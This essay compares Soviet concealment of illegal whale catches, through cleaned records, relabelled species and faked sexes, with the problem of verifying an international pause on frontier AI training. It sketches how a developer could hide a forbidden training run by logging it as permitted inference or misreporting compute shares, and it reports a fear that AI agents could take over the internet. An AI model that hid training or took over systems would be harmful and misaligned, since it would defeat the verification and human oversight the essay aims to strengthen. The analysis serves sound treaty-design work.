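# Verifying an AI Training Pause: Lessons from Secret Violations of Whaling Bans

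## Whaling bans and the proposed pause on AI training

A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, either for a set time or until the parties lift it. Governments have tried several on whaling, first for single species and then, from the mid-1980s, for all commercial hunting. Some AI researchers now want a moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems, usually called a training pause. Parties to any such agreement may be tempted to defect covertly, breaking it in secret while claiming to keep it. Whaling is an unusually well documented case. For about thirty years the Soviet Union sent false catch figures to the international body that set whaling limits, and the true figures came out only after the Cold War.

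### The 1946 convention and its reports

Fifteen nations signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* in Washington in December 1946, and it took effect in November 1948. They wanted whaling to continue, and the preamble gives the convention's purpose as conserving whale stocks to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The convention set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member government has one vote, and attached a rulebook called the Schedule. The IWC can change the Schedule's list of protected species, seasons, closed waters, minimum sizes and catch limits by a three-fourths majority, but a government that objects in time is not bound by the change.

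The first Schedule let factory fleets (ships that process whales at sea, and the catcher boats that supply them) take 16,000 Blue Whale Units a season in Antarctic waters. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Every government had to report its fleets' running total within two days of the end of each week. The IWC was to use these totals to work out when the fleets would reach the limit, and to announce the season's closing date at least two weeks ahead. The shared limit therefore depended on honest weekly figures from every country with a fleet there.

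The reports went to the International Bureau for Whaling Statistics in Sandefjord, Norway. Besides the weekly count, governments had to report the number of whales of each species that every factory ship and land station took, lost and processed, and the quantities of oil, meal and other products. For each whale, they also had to report the date, rough position, species, sex and length. The Schedule even required the tape measure to be steel, with a spike to fix one end in the deck planking.

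But nobody outside the reporting country had to see the whales it caught. Each factory ship carried at least two inspectors, enough for a watch around the clock, but the government with jurisdiction over the ship appointed and paid them. The same government prosecuted any offenders and reported its inspectors' findings to the IWC. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014) reconstructed the Soviet record from declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. They point out that the convention also gave members no way to report each other's violations. The IWC still has no enforcement authority, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026).

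### Right whales, humpbacks, and then all commercial whaling

Right whales were the first to be protected, and those in the Southern Hemisphere had protection from 1935. The 1946 Schedule forbade killing gray whales or any kind of right whale, except for local consumption by aboriginal people. It defined right whales to include bowheads.

The IWC took longer to fully protect humpbacks. The first Schedule barred factory fleets from hunting them in Antarctic waters, but in 1949 the IWC allowed a catch of 1,250. It cut the humpback season to three days in 1952, closed some Antarctic areas to humpback hunting in 1961, and fully protected every humpback population in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963.

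The general moratorium followed almost twenty years later, in 1982, when the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to add a paragraph to the Schedule. *Amendments to the Schedule* gives the text, which sets catch limits "for the killing for commercial purposes of whales from all stocks" at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. It also committed the IWC to assess the effects by 1990 at the latest and to consider setting other limits. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* describes the decision as a pause, adopted because the science was too uncertain for members to agree on catch limits and because they differed over whether whaling was acceptable at all. Like the AI proposals, the moratorium was in form a halt pending better knowledge.

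The moratorium survived its latest challenge in October 2026, when Grenada, at the IWC's Hobart meeting, withdrew a draft resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). According to *Commercial Whaling Opposition*, by the animal welfare group IFAW, three countries still hunt whales commercially: Norway under a formal objection, Iceland under a reservation, and Japan from outside the IWC, which it left in 2019.

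For the comparison with AI, it matters that most of the documented Soviet cheating broke catch limits and species bans, before anyone voted for a general moratorium. The cheating began in 1948 and came to almost 180,000 unreported whales. It ended on a large scale in 1972, when foreign observers boarded the fleets. The Soviet government defied the moratorium openly. It had lodged an objection, and in *Amendments to the Schedule* (1985) it asked the IWC to record that the zero limits were "not binding on USSR, Japan and Norway". It stopped whaling in 1987.

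There is much less evidence of secret violations after 1986. It concerns Japan's coastal whaling, where a Japanese scientist and a former whaling station manager later described routine falsification of records. Ivashchenko and Clapham note that the false records included Bryde's whales taken after the moratorium began.

The whaling evidence mostly shows how a state hides forbidden activity inside an industry that is still allowed to operate, which is probably more useful here than evidence from a total ban. A factory fleet at sea is already suspicious under a total ban, but under a catch limit it can be there legally while reporting false catches. AI data centres would be like the fleet under a catch limit, because no serious proposal would switch them all off.

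### What a training pause would restrict

To train an AI model, developers use thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A training pause would forbid training above a stated limit but allow inference, so people could keep using existing models.

Proposals for a pause usually limit compute, meaning the chips used to build an AI system and the computation they perform. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and explains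 why the treaty limits compute. The chips are expensive and specialised, frontier developers need thousands of them, and the supply chain that makes them is concentrated. A verifier can therefore look for the chips, trace where they went and check what they are doing. A verifier has no comparable way to check in advance what a model will be able to do once training ends.

Compute is still only a proxy for dangerous abilities, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce them. They also expect developers to get more out of the same computation every year as algorithms and data improve. A fixed limit on FLOP would allow more capable models over time even if everyone obeyed it, so they propose restricting some research on algorithms too, through legal prohibitions and several kinds of checking. This part of the design looks weaker than the limit on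 compute, since research ideas don't require buildings or electricity that inspectors could look for.

Checks would have to cover states, companies and data centres. States, above all the United States and China, would have to satisfy one another that they were complying. Companies decide what to train, and a company might deceive its own government as easily as it might cheat with that government's help. Data centres hold the chips and are where inspectors could find evidence. The Soviet state owned its whaling fleets, so the whaling record is less useful for understanding how a private firm might cheat alone.

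### Where matters stand in late 2026

No binding pause on AI training exists, only a series of requests, most of them for something milder. In July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. A pause is the bluntest way to do that. OpenAI's chief scientist responded in favour of "coordinating to slow down future development as needed", and a second company also supported coordinated pacing, but the Center for American Progress observed that neither company had instituted a formal pause.

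The heads of the companies went further in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI soon agreed with him. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

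The agreements Amodei proposed between governments also stopped short of a pause. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he set out several levels of agreement in rising order of difficulty. The most feasible was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers.

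ABC News listed three obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump, whose White House does not want to lose the American lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would hold off for the year. Some doubted the motives behind the essay. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said it made a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic's own position also contained a tension, because its policy chief called in the same days for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, the country whose cooperation an international limit would need most.

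Two groups have gone furthest in working out what governments might sign. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which several existing models exceed, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. The United States and China would lead a coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, and other states would join through a mix of benefits and pressure. Anyone with the computing capacity of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later take over some of the work.

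The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues want it to be global because they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the United States and China without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They acknowledge drawbacks, including the lost benefits of better AI, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspections leak secrets. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

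The AI Futures Project's counterpart is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an international effort to pace the frontier within a broader package of policies. In Plan A, countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote it, have since suggested that the opposite order may be better, and in August they offered four options for the United States to begin with, which they consider promising for an international agreement too:

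- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside users;
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside users and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company publishes;
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine;
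- a ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

They recommend choosing only one of the two middle options. The pause is a stopgap until measures that allow training to resume are ready. They consider the ceiling on risk ideal but the hardest to carry out well.

The two designs require different work from verifiers. Under the draft agreement, they must find every sizeable cluster of chips in the world, including undeclared ones. Rules about shares of compute require auditors inside a few well-known companies to track what the machines are doing. Whaling is more relevant to the second task, because the Soviet government filed false reports about factory ships whose existence was no secret. The ships were enormous, and the Schedule required governments to give notice of every one bound for the Antarctic.

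The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported in May that the two presidents had agreed to resume a dialogue between their governments but had not discussed export controls on chips. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised a modest, non-negotiated exchange of technical practice instead of anything like arms control, and noted that an earlier meeting in Geneva in 2024 had stalled.

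At a second summit, in Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The White House told CBS News that the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An incident channel is useful, but it is a much smaller step than a limit on training, and letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would be a larger step still.

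If the two governments modelled a pause on the 1946 whaling convention, each would count its own chips, inspect its own data centres, punish its own companies and send the other a report. The convention required detailed reports, including the sex of each whale, yet its members still received false figures for three decades. A secret training run might need only months, so a verifier would have to do things that the IWC did not.

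## How the Soviet Union hid its catches

Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales in the Antarctic and the North Pacific between 1946 and 1986, and their government left about 178,700 of them out of its reports. Those totals come from Ivashchenko and Clapham, whose tables add up to slightly less (532,513 killed and 177,130 unreported). The totals differ because the true sperm whale figures are missing for a few North Pacific fleets in a few years. In *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell add 5,600 whales for these gaps, while the tables include only 4,000. The figures below use the larger estimate.

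Some earlier counts were higher. In *A Whale of a Deception*, Clapham and Ivashchenko put the unreported catch at probably more than 200,000 whales. One older estimate of the North Pacific sperm whale catch mistakenly counted females twice.

| Species | Antarctic, reported | Antarctic, killed | North Pacific, reported | North Pacific, killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
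| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 159,286 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 686 | 689 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |
| Bowhead | – | – | 0 | 145 |
| Gray | – | – | 1 | 149 |

The gap between actual and reported catches was largest for Antarctic humpbacks. In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, the fleets *Slava* and *Sovetskaya Ukraina* took about 25,000 of them, roughly nine times as many as the Soviet government reported for the whole period. By contrast, the government reported almost 8,000 more Antarctic fin whales than its fleets had killed. It under-reported sei whales in the Antarctic and over-reported them in the North Pacific.

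The total of 178,700 is a net figure, because the government also reported fin and sei whales that were never caught, and these offset some of the catches it left out. Counting only the species that the government under-reported in each ocean gives a shortfall of about 192,000 whales.

### Cleaning the data

The fleets kept accurate records. *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, reconstructs the paperwork from interviews and formerly secret reports. For each whale, the crew of the catcher boat recorded the species and the time and position of the kill on one side of a form called a whale passport. On the factory ship, scientists recorded the sex, length, blubber thickness and stomach contents on the other side, and a seaman entered the whale in a journal. The state classified all these records as secret, along with doctoral dissertations that used the data.

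Most of the falsification happened afterwards. Every day or every week, the ship's whaling inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling, who normally plotted the catchers' positions, "cleaned" the data. They deleted protected species or relabelled them as fin, sei or minke whales, which were usually legal. They also deleted calves, nursing mothers, whales below the minimum length, and whales of legal species that the fleet had killed in closed waters or out of season.

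At the end of the season they edited the whole record again, sometimes with the help of the fleet's scientists, and left in a few violations to make it look realistic. The Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow then combined the figures from all the fleets and sent the result to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics. One former inspector recalled that fleets sometimes reported to the Bureau directly. Ivashchenko and colleagues think this less likely, since somebody had to make sure the fleets' combined reported catch stayed within the quota.

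The simplest method was to leave whales out of the reports. In November 1966, the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet detoured into the Arabian Sea on its way to the Antarctic and killed more than 300 whales in about two weeks, most of them protected humpback and blue whales. The Soviet government reported that the fleet took 2,727 whales that season, all of legal species. The real catch was 5,127, and two other fleets together left out another 5,323 whales, according to Clapham and Ivashchenko.

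Sometimes the species alone would have given a fleet away. Yuri Mikhalev, a young biologist on the same ship in 1964, saw the crew bring in a Bryde's whale from the Gulf of Aden and the senior biologist log it as a sei whale. When Mikhalev pointed out the three ridges on its head, which no other species has, the senior biologist said the KGB commissar on board had told him what to write. Bryde's whales don't live in Antarctic waters, so a correct entry would have shown that the fleet was hunting on the way there.

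Deleting whales from the records created an accounting problem, because the reported oil and meal still had to match the reported whales, and the fleet's managers had to account for their tonnage at home. In their report for 1967, the State inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok*, a factory fleet in the North Pacific, described how some whales were recorded as others. An undersized fin whale became a sei whale of legal size, a blue whale became a fin whale, and one right whale became two humpbacks. Before the inspectors joined the ship that season, its managers had also been reporting groups of undersized whales as a smaller number of legal ones.

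Some of these conversions appeared even in secret documents. The *Dalniy Vostok*'s production report for 1967 lists 267 humpbacks and no blue, right or gray whales. The scientists and inspectors on the same voyage recorded 36 humpbacks, 43 blue whales, 132 right whales and 124 gray whales. Ivashchenko and colleagues can't fully explain why anyone would falsify a classified report. An outsider who had obtained only this secret report would still have had the wrong catch figures.

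Lengths were easier to change. If a whale was slightly too short, the crew might add half a metre or a metre to its recorded length. But the fleet used a standard table to calculate its output by converting length into weight, so this also inflated the recorded tonnage. To compensate, crews sometimes recorded larger whales as shorter than they were. The resulting excess of recorded lengths just above the legal minimum was one of the statistical signs that the records were wrong.

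The fleets also lied about the sex of the sperm whales they caught. Females are much smaller than males, and most of them were under the legal length. In 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* reported 3,327 sperm whales, including 153 females. It had caught 5,752, including 3,660 females. By 1970 and 1971, anyone checking only the totals would have found an error of less than 5%, because the North Pacific fleets reported 14,079 of the 14,736 sperm whales they caught over the two years. But they reported only 1,789 females when they had killed 9,011.

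The Soviet Union even falsified some catches of whales that it was allowed to hunt. In 1964 its fleets took 1,409 humpbacks in the North Pacific and reported 242, although humpbacks there had no full protection until 1966. Ivashchenko and colleagues suggest that the government may have wanted to avoid criticism of a sharp rise in the catch.

### Why report whales that nobody had caught?

The surplus fin and sei whales have at least two possible explanations. The first is that fleets used them to account for the products of illegal whales. If a fleet came home with oil from blue and right whales that it couldn't declare, it needed to report enough legal whales to explain the oil. Whalers on the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* in the 1970s called catches that existed only in the records "air whales", and used them partly for this purpose. They called whales that they killed but didn't record "green whales".

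The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has proposed a second explanation, that the Soviet Union exaggerated its weekly totals to end the Antarctic season early, so that its rivals would go home and it could carry on hunting without competition or witnesses. Ivashchenko and Clapham didn't test this properly, but after a quick look at the catch data they thought the over-reporting was too small to have worked.

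The first explanation looks better. It matches the conversions that the *Dalniy Vostok*'s inspectors described, and it covers the North Pacific, where there was no shared Antarctic season to cut short. The catch totals are also evidence against Dorsey's idea, because the net surplus of Antarctic fin whales was about 4,000 Blue Whale Units over the entire period, a quarter of the limit for a single season in the 1940s. The totals don't rule out his idea, though, because they wouldn't show inflated weekly reports that someone corrected later. Ivashchenko and Clapham say that the reasons are not entirely clear.

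### Targets that rose with every success

Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* argues that people usually commit environmental crimes for profit, but that profit does not explain the Soviet slaughter of whales. That seems right for the country as a whole, though the financial accounts are hard to interpret. One published calculation found that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it, but it relied on the falsified catch figures and on prices from elsewhere in Europe. Internal reports suggest that the large new fleets made what Soviet accountants called a profit until the end of the 1960s.

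The people on the ships, however, had good reason to whale illegally. The State Planning Committee set five-year, annual and monthly production targets. Crews earned a bonus of 25% of salary for meeting their target and 60% for beating it by 20%. Whaling already paid unusually well, so jobs were hard to get. Captains who fell short risked demotion, and managers could decline to rehire workers who performed poorly. The production reports named the catcher boats that had missed their monthly targets and criticised their harpooners.

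A good season generally led to a higher target. In 1961–62 the fleet *Sovetskaya Rossiya* had to produce 128,500 tons and produced almost 142,000. Its next target was 138,150 tons, which it beat by 11.5%. The ministry then doubled its target for the North Pacific, where the fleet had done well. In his memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, Berzin (2008), a biologist who headed the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok, calls this a bewitched circle in which nobody dared to miss the plan, and whoever met it received the chiefs' thanks and a higher plan for the following year. Scientists on the ships warned repeatedly that the whales were running out, but their reports went into secret storage and the planners ignored them.

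The plan also measured "gross output", the calculated weight of all the whales a fleet caught, because the ministry used the same measure for fish. The measure is reasonable for fishing, since a boat lands most of what it catches, but whalers could meet the plan with rotten carcasses. When the catchers killed more whales than the factory ship could process, the crew measured the surplus, stripped off any blubber that was still usable, and threw the rest overboard. They threw some whales back whole after measuring them, and these still counted toward the plan.

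By the mid-1960s, the North Pacific no longer had enough legal whales to meet Soviet production targets. In 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet caught 6,006 whales, and its own inspectors counted 4,391 of them (73%) as illegal. The fleet still missed its target. The inspectors explained that taking only permitted whales would not have guaranteed the planned output, so the fleet had allowed every violation.

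The following year, Moscow wanted more baleen whales (the group that includes blue, fin, humpback and right whales) for the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution. The *Dalniy Vostok* had missed its target for August. In September one of its scout boats found right whales off Sakhalin Island, and the fleet killed the whole group within about a week. It took 126 right whales in the Okhotsk Sea that month and exceeded its monthly output target by 69%. Over the year the fleet reached 121% of its annual target. Ivashchenko and colleagues found no other case of a fleet exceeding its target by more than 20%, the threshold for the higher bonus, though they had only some of the fleets' reports. The higher bonus probably mattered less than the ordinary bonus and the fear of missing the target.

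Officials had justifications ready for anyone who asked. The Soviet Union had started whaling late, they said, and other countries had already killed far more. Every other country was cheating too, so if a Soviet crew spared a whale, some capitalist fleet would kill it anyway. When Mikhalev raised the subject with his ship's commissar, he was told that the Japanese and the Norwegians were all breaking the rules. (Japan did falsify some catches, but there is no evidence that any other country did so on the Soviet scale.)

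Mikhalev and several colleagues eventually took their complaint to the Minister of Fisheries, Alexander Ishkov. Ishkov offered to stop the illegal whaling the next day if they could tell him what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan, but they couldn't. Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, and by his account the minister answered, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!"

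### The inspectors and the telegrams of 1968

The inspectors on Soviet factory ships worked for the same ministry as the crews. They also received every kind of production bonus, including some that the ship's scientists did not get, so an inspector who stopped an illegal hunt cut his own pay along with everyone else's. One of the inspectors on the fleets of Alexei Solyanik, the most successful and ruthless Soviet commander, was Solyanik's son.

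The inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* wrote in their 1967 report that their main task was to help fulfil the plan and to reduce violations of the whaling rules. The fleet killed 132 right whales and 43 blue whales that year, but only one of the right whales and none of the blue whales led to a warning or a fine. The season's penalties covered 618 whales and came to 780 roubles. Another fleet's report for 1968 lists fines totalling 1,540 roubles for 21 people. That is about 73 roubles each, or roughly a week's average pay on a whaling fleet, and captains and harpooners earned well above the average.

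Not all the inspectors were accomplices. In September 1968 the inspector with the *Vladivostok* fleet cabled Moscow to report that the ship was killing protected bowhead whales, and asked the captain to leave the area. The ministry didn't answer at first, and the captain carried on for two more weeks before he received an order to stop.

The *Dalniy Vostok* provides the clearest evidence of what happened when inspectors did their job. That same year, the fleet found many undersized sperm whales and very few legal ones, and its inspectors forbade the crews to hunt the small ones. With the target at risk, the fleet repeatedly asked Moscow what to do. In a coded telegram, a vice-minister, Sergey Studenetskiy, told the inspectors to work with the captains and take "all measures necessary for the unconditional fulfillment of the plan target". By 23 May the fleet had reached its new hunting ground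 and begun what the inspectors themselves called the "large-scale extermination of undersized whales".

Later two more telegrams arrived at the same time. In one, the first vice-minister, Vladimir Kamentsev, called further hunting of illegal whales unacceptable. In the other, two officials, Drozdov and Kogan, suggested that the fleet raise its target by 12,000 tons of raw product. The inspectors took Kamentsev's telegram seriously and strictly warned captains and harpooners. The captains began to avoid nursing mothers, which made up as much as 40% of some groups, and for three days the fleet caught nothing.

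Strict enforcement early in the season left the fleet at only 57.9% of its monthly target, even though illegal whales still made up 44.5% of the output. The ministry then sent instructions, and the inspectors and the fleet's managers agreed to work together to fulfil the plan. Ivashchenko and Clapham don't know why some officials occasionally objected to the violations, but as far as they can tell, the production target always took priority.

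In the telegrams quoted in the inspectors' report, the ministry demanded a result that the fleet could not achieve legally, without plainly ordering it to break the whaling rules. The ministry left the people on the ship to decide how to get that result. Headquarters can have had little doubt that this meant breaking the rules. At a whaling meeting in Moscow in September 1961, officials had heard that 60% of the Soviet fleets' kills in the Antarctic violated the regulations.

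### Voting for limits

Meanwhile, Soviet delegates to the IWC argued for conservation throughout the 1950s. They opposed opening an Antarctic whale sanctuary to hunting. When the IWC proposed lowering the Antarctic limit to 14,500 Blue Whale Units, they supported the cut and professed surprise that seven countries had objected to it.

The Soviet Union gave up little by supporting lower catch limits. It then had one Antarctic fleet out of a total of 16 to 20, and that fleet caught as much as it could whatever the limit was. A lower limit restrained only the countries that obeyed it, which left more whales for the Soviet fleet. Norwegian whalers had worked this out by 1960. At meetings in Norway, some of them argued that the Russians voted for restrictions because they saw the convention only as a restraint on their competitors. Nobody made the charge at the IWC, for fear that the Soviet Union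 would walk out.

In the 1960s, Soviet delegates began joining Japan in objecting to almost every reduction in the Antarctic catch limit, and they resisted proposals to put foreign observers on the ships. The Soviet government had agreed to keep to 20% of the Antarctic catch, but its fleets took almost 34% in 1962–63. It had also expanded to four Antarctic fleets just as the IWC began to make deep cuts, to 9,000 units in 1963–64 and 4,500 two years later. A fifth of 4,500 units would not obviously justify sending four enormous fleets south.

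Ivashchenko and Clapham link the change to this growing difficulty of explaining the fleets. If they are right, the Soviet Union wanted a strict limit while it constrained its rivals, and a looser one once it needed a plausible excuse for the size of its own industry. Its votes in the 1950s were not evidence that it was complying.

### The size limit for sperm whales

False reports did more than hide violations. They also led the IWC to make a bad rule.

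The original minimum length for sperm whales was 38 feet (11.6 metres) for factory fleets and 35 feet for land stations. The 38-foot minimum should have spared most females, which are smaller than males. Soviet fleets killed females anyway and reported large numbers of males. Other IWC members concluded from these figures that whalers were taking too many males in the North Pacific. In June 1972 the IWC lowered the minimum to 30 feet (about 9.2 metres) so that whalers would take more females and fewer males. The sources disagree about whether the previous limit was 35 or 38 feet.

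Female sperm whales were actually more depleted than males. Soviet fleets had already killed much of the breeding population, and Japanese whalers, who also misreported the sex of the sperm whales they caught, had depleted it further. The new rule made it legal to kill many of the animals that most needed protection. It also legalised much of what the Soviet fleets had been doing in secret, although nothing suggests that anyone in Moscow planned this.

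### An AI developer under the same pressure

None of this evidence concerns AI, so the following comparison is an inference. The nearest equivalent to the Soviet Ministry of Fisheries would be an organisation that had to deliver more capable models by a deadline and police its own compliance with a training pause. It might be a ministry running a national AI programme, or a company whose compliance staff hold shares that rise in value with each new model, much as the whaling inspectors shared in the bonuses.

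The leaders of such an organisation could bring about a secret training run without ordering one, by insisting on a target that permitted work couldn't reach, as the ministry did in 1968. This suggests that a verifier should ask to see a developer's internal targets and bonus schemes as well as its records of computation. A capability target that nobody could meet within the rules would be a warning, and it might appear months before the first false report. It wouldn't prove a violation, since the developer might be planning for the end of the pause.

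A developer's false reports might also resemble the Soviet ones. The developer could leave a training run out of its records, but it would then have to explain how it had used the chips and electricity, just as the fleets had to explain their oil. It would probably find it easier to log the forbidden training as permitted work, such as running existing models for customers, and exaggerate the amount of that work. Under the rules on shares of compute that Lifland and colleagues have suggested, a developer could report the correct total and falsify only how it was divided, much as the reported total for sperm whales was nearly correct in 1970 and 1971. An auditor would have to check how the chips were used as well as how many there were.

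Regulators enforcing a pause could also repeat the IWC's mistake over sperm whales. They would have to revise the compute threshold (the amount of computation above which training is banned) as methods improved, and would depend partly on developers to tell them how much computation a given ability required. If a developer overstated the amount, regulators might set the threshold too high and permit the training they meant to prevent.

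The comparison is weaker on what the cheater gains. An illegal whale benefited a Soviet crew only by adding weight toward its target under the plan. A developer that trained a model in secret could go on using it, perhaps to speed up its own research, so the temptation to cheat may well be greater. But a company usually needs to sell its models, and customers would notice abilities that no permitted training run could explain. A ministry that wanted the model for its own use would not need to show it to anyone.

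## Writing rules that can be checked

Even before any inspector boarded a ship, the IWC's rules shaped how whalers cheated. Its counting unit treated different species as interchangeable, which made false reports easier to balance. Its exemptions let governments continue hunting legally and openly.

### One unit for several species

The Antarctic limit was a single number of Blue Whale Units. Whaling companies had devised the unit in the 1930s to share out production, and its ratios roughly follow the oil that each species yields. Any mix of species could fill the limit. Here are three imaginary seasons, each of which uses exactly 16,000 units:

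| | Blue whales | Fin whales | Sei whales | Units | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season A | 8,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Season B | 2,000 | 26,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 | 34,000 |
| Season C | 0 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 | 56,000 |

In season A, blue whales account for 8,000 units and fin whales, at half a unit each, account for the other 8,000. By season C, the fleets find no blue whales and kill more than twice as many animals as in season A, but the unit totals alone show only that the same limit was met in all three seasons. The real fleets shifted in the same way, from blue whales to fin whales and then to sei whales.

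The IWC received figures for each species, so its scientists could see the number of blue whales in the reported catch falling. But the limit gave whalers no reason to spare blue whales, and a crew that found one of the last ones could get about twice as much oil from it as from a fin whale.

The unit also made catches easier to falsify. If a fleet recorded an illegal blue whale as two fin whales, the number of units stayed the same and the oil roughly matched. With a separate limit for each species, falsifiers would have had to stay under several limits instead of one. The IWC switched to species limits in 1972, but foreign observers boarded the fleets the same year, so we can't tell how much the better unit contributed to the fall in Soviet cheating.

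### Leaving by the front door

Under the 1946 convention, a government has 90 days to object to a change in the Schedule. One objection opens a further period of at least 90 days in which other governments can object too, so no government has to accept a limit that a rival has rejected. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the 1982 moratorium, but Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections.

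Japan could also keep whaling under the convention's exemption for scientific research. A government can license its own nationals to kill as many whales as it thinks fit for research, and none of the convention's other rules apply to those whales. The convention also requires the licence holder to process the whales as far as practicable, so selling the meat is legal. Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in 1987 and killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 seasons. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005, with planned annual catches of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

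Australia challenged JARPA II at the International Court of Justice, which ruled against Japan in March 2014 by twelve votes to four. The judges accepted that the programme could broadly be called scientific research, but asked whether its design and conduct were reasonable for its stated aims. They didn't try to establish what Japanese officials privately wanted. Japan had not properly justified its sample sizes or adequately considered non-lethal methods. The research was supposed to compare species, but the fleet had taken no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in seven seasons. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers.

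Japan revoked the permits. In 2015 it began a new programme with an annual catch of 333 minke whales, and it left the IWC four years later.

The court found that this whaling broke the rules, but Japan had done it openly. Other governments knew who was hunting, where, and roughly how many whales were taken, so they could protest or sue. They could not respond to the Soviet catches because they did not know about them.

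The Soviet case suggests that a lawful exit does not remove the reason to lie. The Soviet government could have objected to the full protection of southern humpbacks, but it chose to hunt them secretly. An open objection would have encouraged its rivals to object as well. A country that wants a limit to bind everyone else gains more by cheating than by leaving, and a withdrawal clause in a training pause would not change that.

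### Where to draw the line

Published proposals for a pause set very different limits on training. Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27, a thousand times higher, in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Other thresholds fall between these two and trigger duties such as reporting, not bans. California's law SB 53 uses 10^26, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

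The table shows how long a run of each size would take, assuming that an H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and that training achieves half of that.

| Training run | Role of the threshold | On 16 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins (Scher and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 3 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 4 years | 6 hours |
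| 10^25 FLOP | Regulation (Anthropic's recommendation) | 40 years | 2 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Regulation (California) | 400 years | 3 weeks |
| 10^27 FLOP | Ban (Aguirre) | 4,000 years | 8 months |

The column for 16 chips helps explain why Scher and colleagues would let people keep that many outside monitored facilities, because a cluster that small would need years to reach the banned level. In a large data centre, though, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes only an afternoon, so a verifier would need almost continuous monitoring. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would leave months to notice a violation.

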